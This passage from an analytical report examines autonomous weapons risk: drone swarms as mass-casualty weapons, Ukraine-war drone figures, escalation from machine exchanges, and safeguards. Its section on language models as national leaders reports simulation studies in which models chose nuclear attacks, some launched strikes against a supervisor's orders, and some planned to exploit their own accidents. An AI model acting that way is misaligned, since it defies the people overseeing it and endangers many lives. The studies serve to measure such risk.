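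Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, also uses this argument against Arkin's claim that robots would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. He objects that the comparison assumes robots would fight in the same places and against the same people as soldiers. He likens this to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. If autonomous weapons are cheap and need no crews, governments may attack more often and choose different victims, so even a very low error rate would not guarantee fewer deaths.

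### What operators limit

Russell's central claim is that autonomy removes a limit on killing because autonomous weapons, unlike rifles, do not each need a soldier. He writes that a million of them need "just a few people to acquire and program them". The number of deaths would then depend on production and money.

A pilot usually flies one remotely piloted drone at a time, and flying more adds strain. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, Kallenborn (2020) cites a RAND study in which about a third of the US Air Force drone operators in a focus group showed signs of burnout. He thinks a swarm of tens of thousands of attack drones could not have an operator for each one.

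The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how tight this limit is. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia's drone forces had 80,000 members and planned to have 165,500 in 2026 (Ukrinform, *Syrskyi*). He also estimated that Russia plans to make 7.3 million first-person-view (FPV) drones that year (Romanenko 2026, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*). These are small drones that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. If both plans succeed, Russia will have about 44 new FPV drones a year for each member of the force, or less than one a week. Many members are not pilots, but a pilot can fly several drones in a day.

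The need for pilots probably limits how many drones an army can use at once more than how many it can use in a year. A thousand pilots who each fly ten drones a day, one at a time, could use a million in 100 days but would never have more than a thousand in the air. Full autonomy would let their commander launch far more at once, so the drones could strike before the victims could take shelter or anyone could intervene. It would make an even bigger difference to a group with only a few pilots.

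Russell's "few people" leaves out everyone who would build, store, maintain and transport a million weapons. But those people would not have to kill anyone themselves, and many would not need to know what the weapons were for.

### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, released a short film, *Slaughterbots*. In it, an arms manufacturer presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and kills them with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and university students. Russell recalls that when he showed the film at the United Nations talks in Geneva, Russia's ambassador angrily said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

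Scharre criticised the film on different grounds in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), calling it effective propaganda but "very much science fiction". He agreed that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues answered him in January 2018, and the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces much of their reply.

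Russell and his colleagues pointed to the Switchblade, a small American drone for attacking people that was already in mass production but still needed a radio link to a human. They expected an arms race to make such drones smaller and cheaper, and autonomy to increase demand. Since then, Ukraine and Russia have made small attack drones by the million, so the group's forecast of numbers has held up well. But both armies bought those drones to fight each other, and people pilot nearly all of them. Scharre's doubt that governments would build them specifically for mass killing has also held up so far.

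The two sides disagreed most sharply about defences. Scharre wrote that chicken wire could stop the film's drones, and that the US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam or otherwise disable small drones. Russell and his colleagues replied that a strong motive doesn't guarantee a working defence. During the Blitz of 1940 and 1941, German aircraft flew 40,000 bomber sorties against major British cities. Britain had a strong motive to stop them, but by the end its countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective.

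The Blitz is a fair reason not to rely on future inventions, but it also shows how much bombing a population can survive with poor defences. It killed about 43,000 civilians, roughly one per sortie, in a country of more than 45 million, even though each bomber carried far more explosive than a small drone can.

The evidence from Ukraine is mixed. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety who shares Russell's fears, writes that 75 percent of some types of drone never reach their targets. He attributes this to jamming, nets, guns and other defences, but doesn't say how much each contributes. Jamming a pilot's radio link would not stop a fully autonomous drone, so more of them might get through. Nets and guns would still work, although Choussat doubts that any defence could cover a whole city. Scharre was right that defences exist, but they work best when installed in advance,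 and people in a place like a market usually don't expect drones.

Both sides expected terrorists to use drones. Scharre thought governments could no longer prevent crude homemade autonomous weapons but could keep large stocks of military ones out of terrorists' hands. Russell and his colleagues replied that the Islamic State group had a budget of about $2 billion in 2015, enough for millions of such weapons "if they were available on the black market". But the group had to spend much of that money on fighting and on governing the land it held, and it could not have bought or stored millions of weapons without its enemies noticing.

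Kallenborn reports that the Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul, Iraq, and that a Syrian rebel group sent 13 drones against two Russian bases in January 2018. Russia said it stopped all 13, while the group claimed to have destroyed an air-defence launcher, which Kallenborn could not confirm. These attacks show intent and some skill, but they were thousands of times smaller than the kind Russell fears. According to CTC Sentinel (2025), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, the drone technology used in Ukraine is within reach of well-supported extremist groups.

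Autonomy would help terrorists most with Scharre's fourth assumption, since a large attack would no longer require many trained people. But Kallenborn notes that getting drones to coordinate with one another is a serious technical challenge, especially for groups without state backing. Some commenters on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a 2026 forum discussion of Choussat's article, add that intelligence services have more chances to discover a project that needs money, engineers and repeated tests than to discover a lone attacker. Others reply that a state could supply the finished weapons, as Iran has supplied drones to Hezbollah.

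In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, which ended the exchange, Scharre (2018) predicted larger drone attacks with more autonomy but still doubted that terrorists could reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. He also wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible and differed over "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react to technology" (CNAS, 2018). Events since then support his doubt about terrorists, but the larger danger probably comes from states, which already have the drones.

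### Whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and terrorism, examined whether Russell's label, "weapon of mass destruction", was correct. One difficulty is that the US government alone has used 20 definitions of the term. Some list types of weapon, so they give no way to classify a new one. Others are based on the harm done, so they would include the airliners that hijackers flew into buildings on 11 September 2001.

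He therefore asked why people treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as special, and found three reasons: they can kill a great many people, they cannot easily spare civilians, and they kill in unusual ways, such as through radiation or disease. He concluded that armed, fully autonomous swarms share the first two features but not the third, since they use ordinary bullets and explosives. He considered two enough to classify these swarms as weapons of mass destruction, but did not extend the label to swarms whose targets a human chooses.

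His first test is rather too easy for drones to meet. He imagines 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles, which could kill on a huge scale, but so could 10,000 ordinary bombers. In both cases the number of deaths depends on the size of the arsenal, whereas a single nuclear bomb can destroy a city.

The second test and the film could both describe the same machine, though they seem to conflict. Kallenborn's swarms qualify because they cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, while Russell fears drones that can pick out one face or every man of a certain age. Software may be unable to judge whether a farmer with a rifle is a combatant, yet be accurate enough to single out people by visible ethnic features. An attacker who wants to wipe out an ethnic group does not need to distinguish combatants from civilians.

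Kallenborn expects swarms to be effective against crowds but poor as a deterrent, because a threat deters only if the enemy believes it will work. He cites a count of 537 products for stopping aerial drones. Choussat disagrees and thinks weaker states may use swarms to deter stronger ones, because a swarm could threaten a city without spreading uncontrollably as a biological weapon could. Kallenborn's argument is stronger when the enemy has time to prepare defences. But unarmed citizens have hardly any defences, so a swarm that is unreliable against an army could still be very effective for a government attacking its own people.

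### Drone production and deaths in 2025 and 2026

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* reports that Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. By July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky put annual output at 10 million and was aiming for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). The 10 million figure is well above the 7 million that a deputy defence minister had planned for the year, and Zelensky had a reason to give a high figure because he was seeking foreign money for the expansion.

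The estimate for Russia comes from its enemy's intelligence service, but it is consistent with the forecast of the European Union's defence commissioner, who said in March that he expected Russia to use between 7 and 9 million drones in 2026 (RBC-Ukraine, *Up to 9 million drones*). Syrskyi also says that Russia makes more than 400 long-range drones a day, or about 150,000 a year. The United States makes only about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg figure that Euromaidan Press cites. China makes most of the world's civilian drones but publishes no comparable figure for military ones.

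Almost none of these drones are fully autonomous. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) stated in July that every drone still needed at least one human operator, though the drones at Zaporizhzhia may have been an exception. Choussat attributes the need for operators to the difficulty of telling friends from enemies on a battlefield, which would not stop an attacker who didn't care whom the drones killed.

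The number of drones produced is a poor guide to the number of people killed. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) attributes 60 percent of the Russian army's losses to FPV drones, and Choussat attributes 80 percent of the war's casualties to drones of all kinds. Ukraine claims to have killed or wounded a little over 400,000 Russian soldiers in 2025. If drones caused between 60 and 80 percent of those casualties, and Ukraine used all 4 million drones it made that year, it used between 12 and 17 drones for each soldier killed or wounded. If a quarter of the casualties died, it used between 50 and 67 drones for each death.

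This is a rough estimate. Ukraine may exaggerate Russian losses, many of its drones carry cameras instead of explosives, and pilots often attack vehicles or buildings. UNN's *RF plans to produce over 7.3 million strike drones in 2026* reports that Ukrainian forces struck more than 160,000 targets of all kinds in April 2026. If drones struck all of these targets, and Ukraine used drones as fast as Zelensky says it makes them, it used about five per target. That is far fewer than the roughly 60 drones per death, which suggests that many hits kill no one.

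Soldiers are also hard to kill because they spread out, dig in and watch the sky. A drone that reached an unprotected crowd would probably kill more people than one that reached a trench, as the three deaths at Zaporizhzhia suggest. But having enough drones for a massacre does not mean that one will happen. Russia and Ukraine have had millions of drones, and United Nations monitors confirmed about 2,500 Ukrainian civilian deaths from all weapons in 2025.

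### Drones, bombs and nuclear weapons

The table gives estimates of how many drones mass killing would take at two death rates. The lower rate is the battlefield estimate of one death for every 60 drones. The higher rate is based on the assumption that one drone in four reaches its target and kills one person.

| Death rate | 5,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths | 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 60 drones | 300,000 drones | 6 million drones | 6 billion drones |
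| 1 per 4 drones | 20,000 drones | 400,000 drones | 400 million drones |

Ukraine already makes enough drones in a year to kill 100,000 people at either rate. Killing 100 million at the higher rate would take Ukraine's entire output for 40 years, or more than 13 years if each drone that arrived killed three people. Several great powers could build up such an arsenal faster, but survivors would hide and other governments would have time to respond. Large numbers of small drones could therefore kill as many people as a mass-casualty accident, or far more, but a global catastrophe by this route alone is very unlikely with drones like today's.

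Bombers have killed 100,000 people with far fewer machines. In March 1945, about 280 American aircraft burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed roughly 100,000 people. The aircraft carried around 3,000 airmen, so more than 30 people died for each airman. The link between deaths and personnel that Russell describes for rifles was already weak for bombers, and it almost disappeared at Hiroshima, where one bomb killed between 90,000 and 146,000 people, including some 20,000 soldiers, by Kallenborn's figures.

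Drones look cheap compared with developing nuclear weapons. Choussat prices a simple attack drone at about $500, so the drones for 100,000 deaths would cost $200 million at the higher death rate and $3 billion at the lower one, not counting autonomy, storage, transport and losses before launch. The American programme that built the first nuclear bombs cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or tens of billions in today's money. Drones would be a slow and unreliable way to kill so many people for a state that already has nuclear weapons, but a state without them could use drones to kill a similar number for much less money.

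But such a state usually has cheaper methods. Commenters in the 2026 forum discussion pointed out that armies can already kill indiscriminately with unguided bombs or by starving a city under siege. Drones add most where those methods don't suit the killer, because they could select victims, leave valuable buildings standing and let a few people carry out the killing. Russell also stresses that an attacker could raise the number of deaths gradually, from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand, without crossing a line as obvious as the first use of a nuclear weapon.

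### Armies that cannot refuse an order

Russell wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons would suit repression because they are "immune to bribery or pleas for mercy". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, developed this argument in a 2026 essay. He wrote that an army of machines would remove a check on repression, because even dictators need many people to carry out their orders and some of those people will refuse to do terrible things.

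Soldiers have sometimes changed the course of events by refusing orders, but disobedience is an unreliable safeguard against mass killing. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Tiananmen Square, but his superiors replaced him, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. Governments planning a massacre have often found enough people willing to kill. Disobedience works best when many people refuse together and each has some reason to think that others will.

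This argument also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. If one loyal officer can approve targets for a thousand drones, a government needs very few loyal officers. A rule that a human must approve every attack would help little unless it also required many different people to take part. Drones would still need technicians, who could sabotage them or refuse to maintain them. But technicians are fewer than soldiers and easier to watch, and they may be far from the victims.

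Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought add that someone might secretly build loyalty to one person into a military system. A general who plans a coup today has to recruit officers one by one, and any of them may report him. Secretly changing the software that a whole drone fleet shares would involve fewer people, so shared software is dangerous even if it never malfunctions.

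Still, controlling the weapons is only part of holding power. The plotters would also need officials to collect taxes, engineers to run power stations and citizens to go to work. Drones could threaten all these people but could not do their jobs. Armies also still depend mainly on soldiers, who can disobey orders. Losing that safeguard would be a more serious danger if machines did most of the fighting than it is with the drones of 2026.

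### More targets within the law

Large numbers could also lead armies that obey the law to kill more people. Yuval Shany, an Israeli specialist in international law, shares Shereshevsky's concern about the volume of targets. The concern is serious because the laws of war require a commander to compare each attack's expected harm to civilians with its military advantage, but set no overall limit on the number of civilians a campaign may kill.

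Suppose each attack is lawful and kills two civilians. A campaign that attacked all 100 targets a year in Shereshevsky's example of a human-led process would kill 200 civilians a year. At 50 targets a day, it would kill 36,500 a year, although no single decision would look worse than before.

An army with a long target list but too few pilots has to leave some targets alone. Fully autonomous drones need no pilots, so an army with enough of them could attack almost everything on its list.

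The law limits mass killing to some extent, because a less important target justifies less harm to civilians. The ten-thousandth target is probably less important than the tenth, so a careful commander would reject more attacks as the list grew longer. Better information could also let an army make a few precise strikes instead of shelling a whole district. These restraints depend on someone honestly assessing the value of each target, and a hurried officer may simply accept the value the software assigns.

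## Whether fast machine exchanges could start or widen a war

A mistaken attack on a rival's warship might kill a few dozen people, far fewer than a drone massacre could. But if the rival is a nuclear power and its government retaliates, the mistake could lead to a war that kills 100 million people. Several things would have to go wrong one after another, and machines control only some of them.

### From a mistaken shot to nuclear war

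| Step | Who controls it | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon attacks a rival's forces by mistake, or seems to | The machine, within limits that people set | Distance between the two forces |
| The rival's weapons fire back automatically | The machines, if commanders have allowed it | Orders to fire only at incoming missiles |
| Both sides suffer losses before leaders know the cause | Mostly the machines | A ceasefire order, or empty magazines |
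| A government retaliates deliberately | Leaders | An inquiry, an apology, a phone call |
| The war becomes nuclear and spreads to many cities | Leaders | Fear of the other side's arsenal |

Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that each step needs its own evidence. Proof that weapons misfire, for example, does not show that governments go to war over misfires.

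Full autonomy matters most for the automatic response and the early losses. A ship's captain under fire may also shoot back within seconds, but can decide that one stray missile was an accident. Two autonomous swarms could destroy much of each other before a head of government learned that shooting had begun.

Leaders still decide whether to retaliate after the first exchange, and they have often chosen not to. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, which, like India, has nuclear weapons. Nobody died, but India took two days to admit the mistake. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. That November a missile killed two people in Poland, a member of NATO, and early reports blamed Russia. By the next day, Poland and NATO had concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Even after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing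 290 people, Iran did not widen its fight with the United States.

In all these cases leaders had time to find out what had happened, and no machine had fired back in the meantime. After an automatic exchange, each side would have losses and might believe that the other had started it. Autonomy also complicates any apology, because software is known to fail and a government can plausibly blame a malfunction whether its attack was accidental or deliberate.

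### A war game with autonomous forces

RAND, an American research organisation, tested some of these steps in a war game and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players represented China, the United States and American allies such as Japan in a future conflict where both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published a summary of the moves.

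China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, a central AI system that advised commanders, but the attack had little effect because the ship was so old-fashioned. American and Japanese warships then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their missile defences to full autonomy, while China only watched.

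Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the fleets around the islands, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

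RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the summary of moves shows misunderstanding more clearly than speed. The AI's strangest decision, the one-ship blockade, confused the Americans but did not rush them, and people made the decision to sink the submarine.

The researchers drew a more useful distinction between who makes the decisions and who is in danger. They thought escalation least likely when people decide and machines do the fighting, because people can hold back and losing a machine matters less. They thought it most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. China was closer to the second arrangement, with an AI directing crewed ships and submarines. But caution put Japan and the United States at a disadvantage, since they spent much of the game reacting to China's moves.

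One game cannot establish how often such a crisis would end in war. Different players might have ignored the blockade or apologised for the cargo ship. Neither country had large forces of this kind in 2020, so the game also rested on assumptions about how the machines would behave. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a more general weakness of war games, a strong bias towards action. Players come wanting to take part, and none of them will die if they choose badly. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends more games.

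### The pressure to strike first

A weapon can make war more likely even if it never malfunctions. In 1985 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called a weapon destabilising if it gave governments in a crisis more reason to launch a nuclear attack, especially before they had checked their information. Altmann and Sauer extend this idea to autonomous weapons. If swarms are hard to stop, the side that attacks first may destroy the other's swarm before it can act.

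A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a government expects to lose *L*₁ if it strikes first, *L*₂ if its rival does, and nothing if neither attacks. If it believes that the rival will otherwise attack with probability *q*, waiting costs it *q* × *L*₂ on average. Striking first is the less costly choice when

*q* > *L*₁ / *L*₂

Suppose a government would lose 90 if it struck first, 100 if its rival did, and nothing if neither attacked. It should wait unless it is more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming. If swarms give the first attacker such an advantage that striking first would mean losing only 40, a suspicion of just over 40 percent is enough to justify striking first. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid.

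Nuclear weapons usually weaken this pressure. A government that attacks a country with missile submarines at sea can still lose its own cities, so it gains little by striking first. Swarms would change this only if they seemed able to find the submarines or disable the people who command them. Altmann and Sauer point out that even drones carrying a few hundred grams of explosive could be used to assassinate political and military leaders. A leader who fears dying in the first minutes of a war may give subordinates more freedom to retaliate, and more people could then make a fatal mistake.

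In a 2019 article, the political scientist Michael Horowitz separated the effects of speed from those of reduced human control. Speed makes leaders fear that they could lose almost at once, which favours striking first. Reduced control can make them more cautious, because they have reason to hold back weapons they do not trust. Horowitz also emphasised uncertainty about what a rival's weapons can do. Satellite photographs show how many tanks a country has but not what its software does, so a rival may assume the worst and hurry to build its own autonomous weapons.

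A government might also threaten a rival by announcing that its weapons will fire automatically at anyone who crosses a certain line, so that the rival cannot hope for a last-minute change of mind. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible for this reason.

Such a threat works only if the rival believes it, but Altmann and Sauer note that an autonomous weapon may look identical to a remotely controlled one. A rival that thinks the threat is a bluff may cross the line, and then nobody can call off the attack. Players in RAND's game changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. They also seem to have found that crewed forces deter better, perhaps because a government shows more commitment by putting its own people in danger than by sending machines.

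### Petrov's decision in 1983

Stanislav Petrov's refusal to believe his computer is the most famous example used to argue for keeping a person between a warning and a response. He was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983, a very tense time in the Cold War. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

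Petrov doubted the computer's report partly because it showed only a small number of missiles. He also knew that the satellite warning system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, though real missiles might not yet have come over the horizon. He reported a false alarm, but later said he had been only about 50 percent sure.

Petrov's case shows that a person can use knowledge that the designers left out of the machine. A programmer could have covered one of his reasons with a rule to ignore any attack of fewer than 20 missiles. Writing a rule for how much to distrust a new system's warnings is much harder.

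Petrov's case does not show that people can reliably catch errors. He later said that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. The Korean airliner is a counterexample, because people decided to destroy it even after Soviet air defence had followed it on and off for about two hours.

If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had some minutes to look for confirmation, and the radars would still have shown nothing. His superiors might have waited, or they might have launched for fear of losing their missiles on the ground. Payne points out that historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear war between great powers. We therefore cannot tell from the false alarms people caught how often they would miss one.

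Altmann and Sauer observe that Cold War officers had time to check an alarm because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. If two swarms of autonomous weapons must respond to each other within a fraction of a second, nobody can check an alarm as Petrov did while the exchange is under way. People can still investigate afterwards, when a government has to decide what the exchange meant.

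### Losing machines instead of people

The best reason to doubt that a clash between machines would lead to war is that governments seem to care less about losing machines than about losing people. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this with war games in which national security professionals faced the same crisis, except that the enemy had shot down a drone in some games and a crewed aircraft in others. Players who had lost a drone retaliated with less force. He calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and also supports it with a survey experiment and historical cases.

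Real events fit this pattern fairly well. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Donald Trump prepared air strikes but cancelled them, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 an American drone crashed into the Black Sea after a Russian fighter collided with it. The United States protested but did not retaliate with force.

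These cases do not prove that leaders would have retaliated if the aircraft had carried a crew. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people, and President Richard Nixon did not retaliate. Leaders may hold back because they do not want a war, with or without a crew on board.

The restraint also depends on what the machines hit. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A swarm that destroyed only another swarm might cause a diplomatic crisis, but one that sank a crewed destroyer would put the ship's government under far more pressure to respond.

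Lin-Greenberg's finding can be true even if machines also make leaders readier to use force, as happened with uncrewed aircraft in war games that Altmann and Sauer refer to. If drones double the number of armed incidents but make each one a third as likely to lead to war, the total risk falls by a third. If they triple the number of incidents and only halve the chance that each one leads to war, the total risk rises by half. Researchers do not yet have reliable figures for either effect.

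RAND's game also suggests how restraint could fail. China may have thought it safe to shoot down uncrewed aircraft, but Japan and the United States decided they had tolerated enough and sank a crewed submarine. A government that expects no retaliation for destroying machines may keep destroying them until it crosses the other side's limit.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also put language models, the software behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. An early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, with ten simulations for each of three opening situations.

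In the simulations, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions, which for GPT-3.5 meant roughly one nuclear action per simulation. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attack about 7 percent of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and all five models are now long out of date.

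*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models by Xu and colleagues. Some of the models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

Payne reported much more frequent nuclear use. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of fighting. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

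His games also included accidents, so they are more relevant to malfunctioning weapons than the other simulations are. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those games an accident took GPT-5.2 further than it had chosen to go. But it had already chosen a large nuclear campaign in one and a final nuclear warning in the other, so the accidents worsened nuclear crises that were already under way. Some models also planned to exploit their own accidents, for instance by using the reputation for recklessness to frighten the opponent.

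The design of the game may explain part of the result. In some scenarios, Payne told a player that its opportunity might not come again, and in others he imposed a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

League and Dawson, researchers at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, found a similar effect in a small test. Their models could write any move and at first had no set goal. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, nuclear attacks followed. The researchers ran each version only a few times and do not know whether the models had avoided war because they could choose any move or because they had no goal.

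*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, tested single decisions instead of whole games. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on escalation, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers but threatened it in 8 to 22 percent.

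| Study | Task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight countries, 14 turns | 0 to 0.2 percent of actions, or about 7 percent without safety training |
| Payne | Two rival leaders, up to 40 turns | 95 percent of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question at a time | Under 2 percent of answers |
| League and Dawson | Two rival countries, moves in free text | No attacks until one side had a goal to win |

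These rates measure different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 percent of games would include at least one. Counting whole games rather than individual choices accounts for much of the gap, but the scenarios and the players' goals probably matter too.

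None of this is good evidence about a weapon's targeting software, which does not assess whether a rival is bluffing or how a retreat would look to allies. Mistaking an airliner for a bomber is a recognition error, and the rate of such errors is unrelated to how often a language model produces nuclear threats in a story. A weapon could start a crisis by hitting the wrong ship even if its software had no tendency to escalate.

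The experiments are more relevant to the advice leaders might receive when deciding whether to retaliate. The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying than the average answer. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers in 24 percent of cases. An official who asked only once would not see the inconsistency. The models also chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States, though the researchers say some such differences may reflect real strategy.

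James Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy, argues that decision-support systems will be destabilising because they replace human empathy and intuition. Whether they do so depends on how leaders use them. A president may read a model's answer beside the views of generals and diplomats, while a staff officer may have only three minutes to write a recommendation. The simulations test neither situation, since no human receives the models' advice. Jensen and colleagues also did not put their questions to human experts, so their rates cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than the people they would advise. They cite an earlier war game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

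### How likely the whole chain is

A weapons accident could cause a global catastrophe mainly by leading to war between nuclear powers, because the supply of drones and ammunition limits the harm it could do in other ways. An accident may still be very unlikely to lead to such a war.

Suppose a weapon mistakenly attacks a rival's forces. To illustrate the risk with invented numbers, say there is a 50 percent chance that the rival's machines fire back. If they do, there is a 30 percent chance of serious losses before anyone stops them, then a 10 percent chance that a government retaliates and a war follows, and then a 10 percent chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon. One nuclear explosion would probably kill far fewer than 100 million people, so we add a 50 percent chance that the exchange grows large enough to kill that many. Multiplying these gives each mistaken attack about a 1 in 1,300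 chance of leading to 100 million deaths.

The probabilities of these steps depend on the political situation. In a severe crisis, forces are closer together, commanders have loosened the limits on when their weapons can fire, and leaders expect an attack. If these conditions doubled each of the first four probabilities, the risk would rise sixteenfold, to about 1 in 83. A mistake that two governments could normally settle by telephone might be very dangerous when both had sent their fleets to sea.

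The real figures could be much lower or higher. There is decent evidence that weapons hit the wrong targets and that leaders often decline to retaliate, but almost none about what happens in between, because no public record shows two rivals' fully autonomous weapons starting a fight with each other. It is also unclear how much autonomy adds to the danger that crewed forces already pose. Machines could fire back faster than sailors, but if nobody died in the exchange, the two governments would find it easier to stop.

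## Whether design, rules of use and law can contain the risk

Engineers and commanders can reduce these dangers by giving a weapon fewer shots, limiting the area it searches or requiring a human to approve each target. But each safeguard addresses only some of the ways a weapon can cause a disaster. Each also makes the weapon less useful in battle, so an army under pressure has a reason to drop the safeguard.

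### Limits on area, time and type of target

A weapon that encounters fewer harmless objects will attack fewer of them by mistake. In the earlier example, a thousand drones examined a million civilian vehicles and attacked about 50. If their commander cut the search area to a tenth of its size and the vehicles were evenly spread, the drones would attack about five. Commanders can also keep autonomous weapons away from a rival's forces, so that a mistake is less likely to start a war.

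Work writes that the American military has deliberately restricted the targets, search areas and search times of its autonomous weapons.

Restricting where a weapon can search lets some targets escape. The TASM, an American anti-ship missile that was never used in combat, had to search everywhere its target could have sailed since launch. If the target can move 15 miles in that time, it may be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square miles. A commander worried about hitting merchant ships could restrict the search to within 5 miles of the target's last known position, but that covers only a ninth of the circle. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the missile will fail to find it eight times out of nine.

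A weapon can also stay within its programmed limits and still attack the wrong people. Refugees may drive into an area that was empty at launch. An enemy may broadcast false satellite-navigation signals, so that a drone attacks miles outside its permitted area while its computer calculates that it is inside. A drone restricted to military trucks may attack a civilian lorry that its software misidentifies as one. Physical surroundings are a more dependable safeguard. The CAPTOR mine, for example, lay in water too deep for any civilian to be there.

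### Magazines, timers and stop commands

A small magazine limits the damage one weapon can do, but an army then needs more weapons, each with its own engine and sensors, to do the same job. Launching them all together can also undo the benefit, because three hundred drones with one missile each can make as many wrong attacks as fifty with six. To limit the damage from a shared fault, the army would have to launch its drones in small waves and check what each wave had hit before sending the next, and the enemy could use the pauses to recover or move.

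A timer can disarm a weapon that nobody can recall. In a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, states agreed on such a rule for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least nine in ten must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. An army that scattered 10,000 mines could therefore leave ten still working after 120 days. A drone's timer would run for minutes or hours, and might expire just before a real target appeared. The timer should be separate from the targeting software, because otherwise one fault could disable both.

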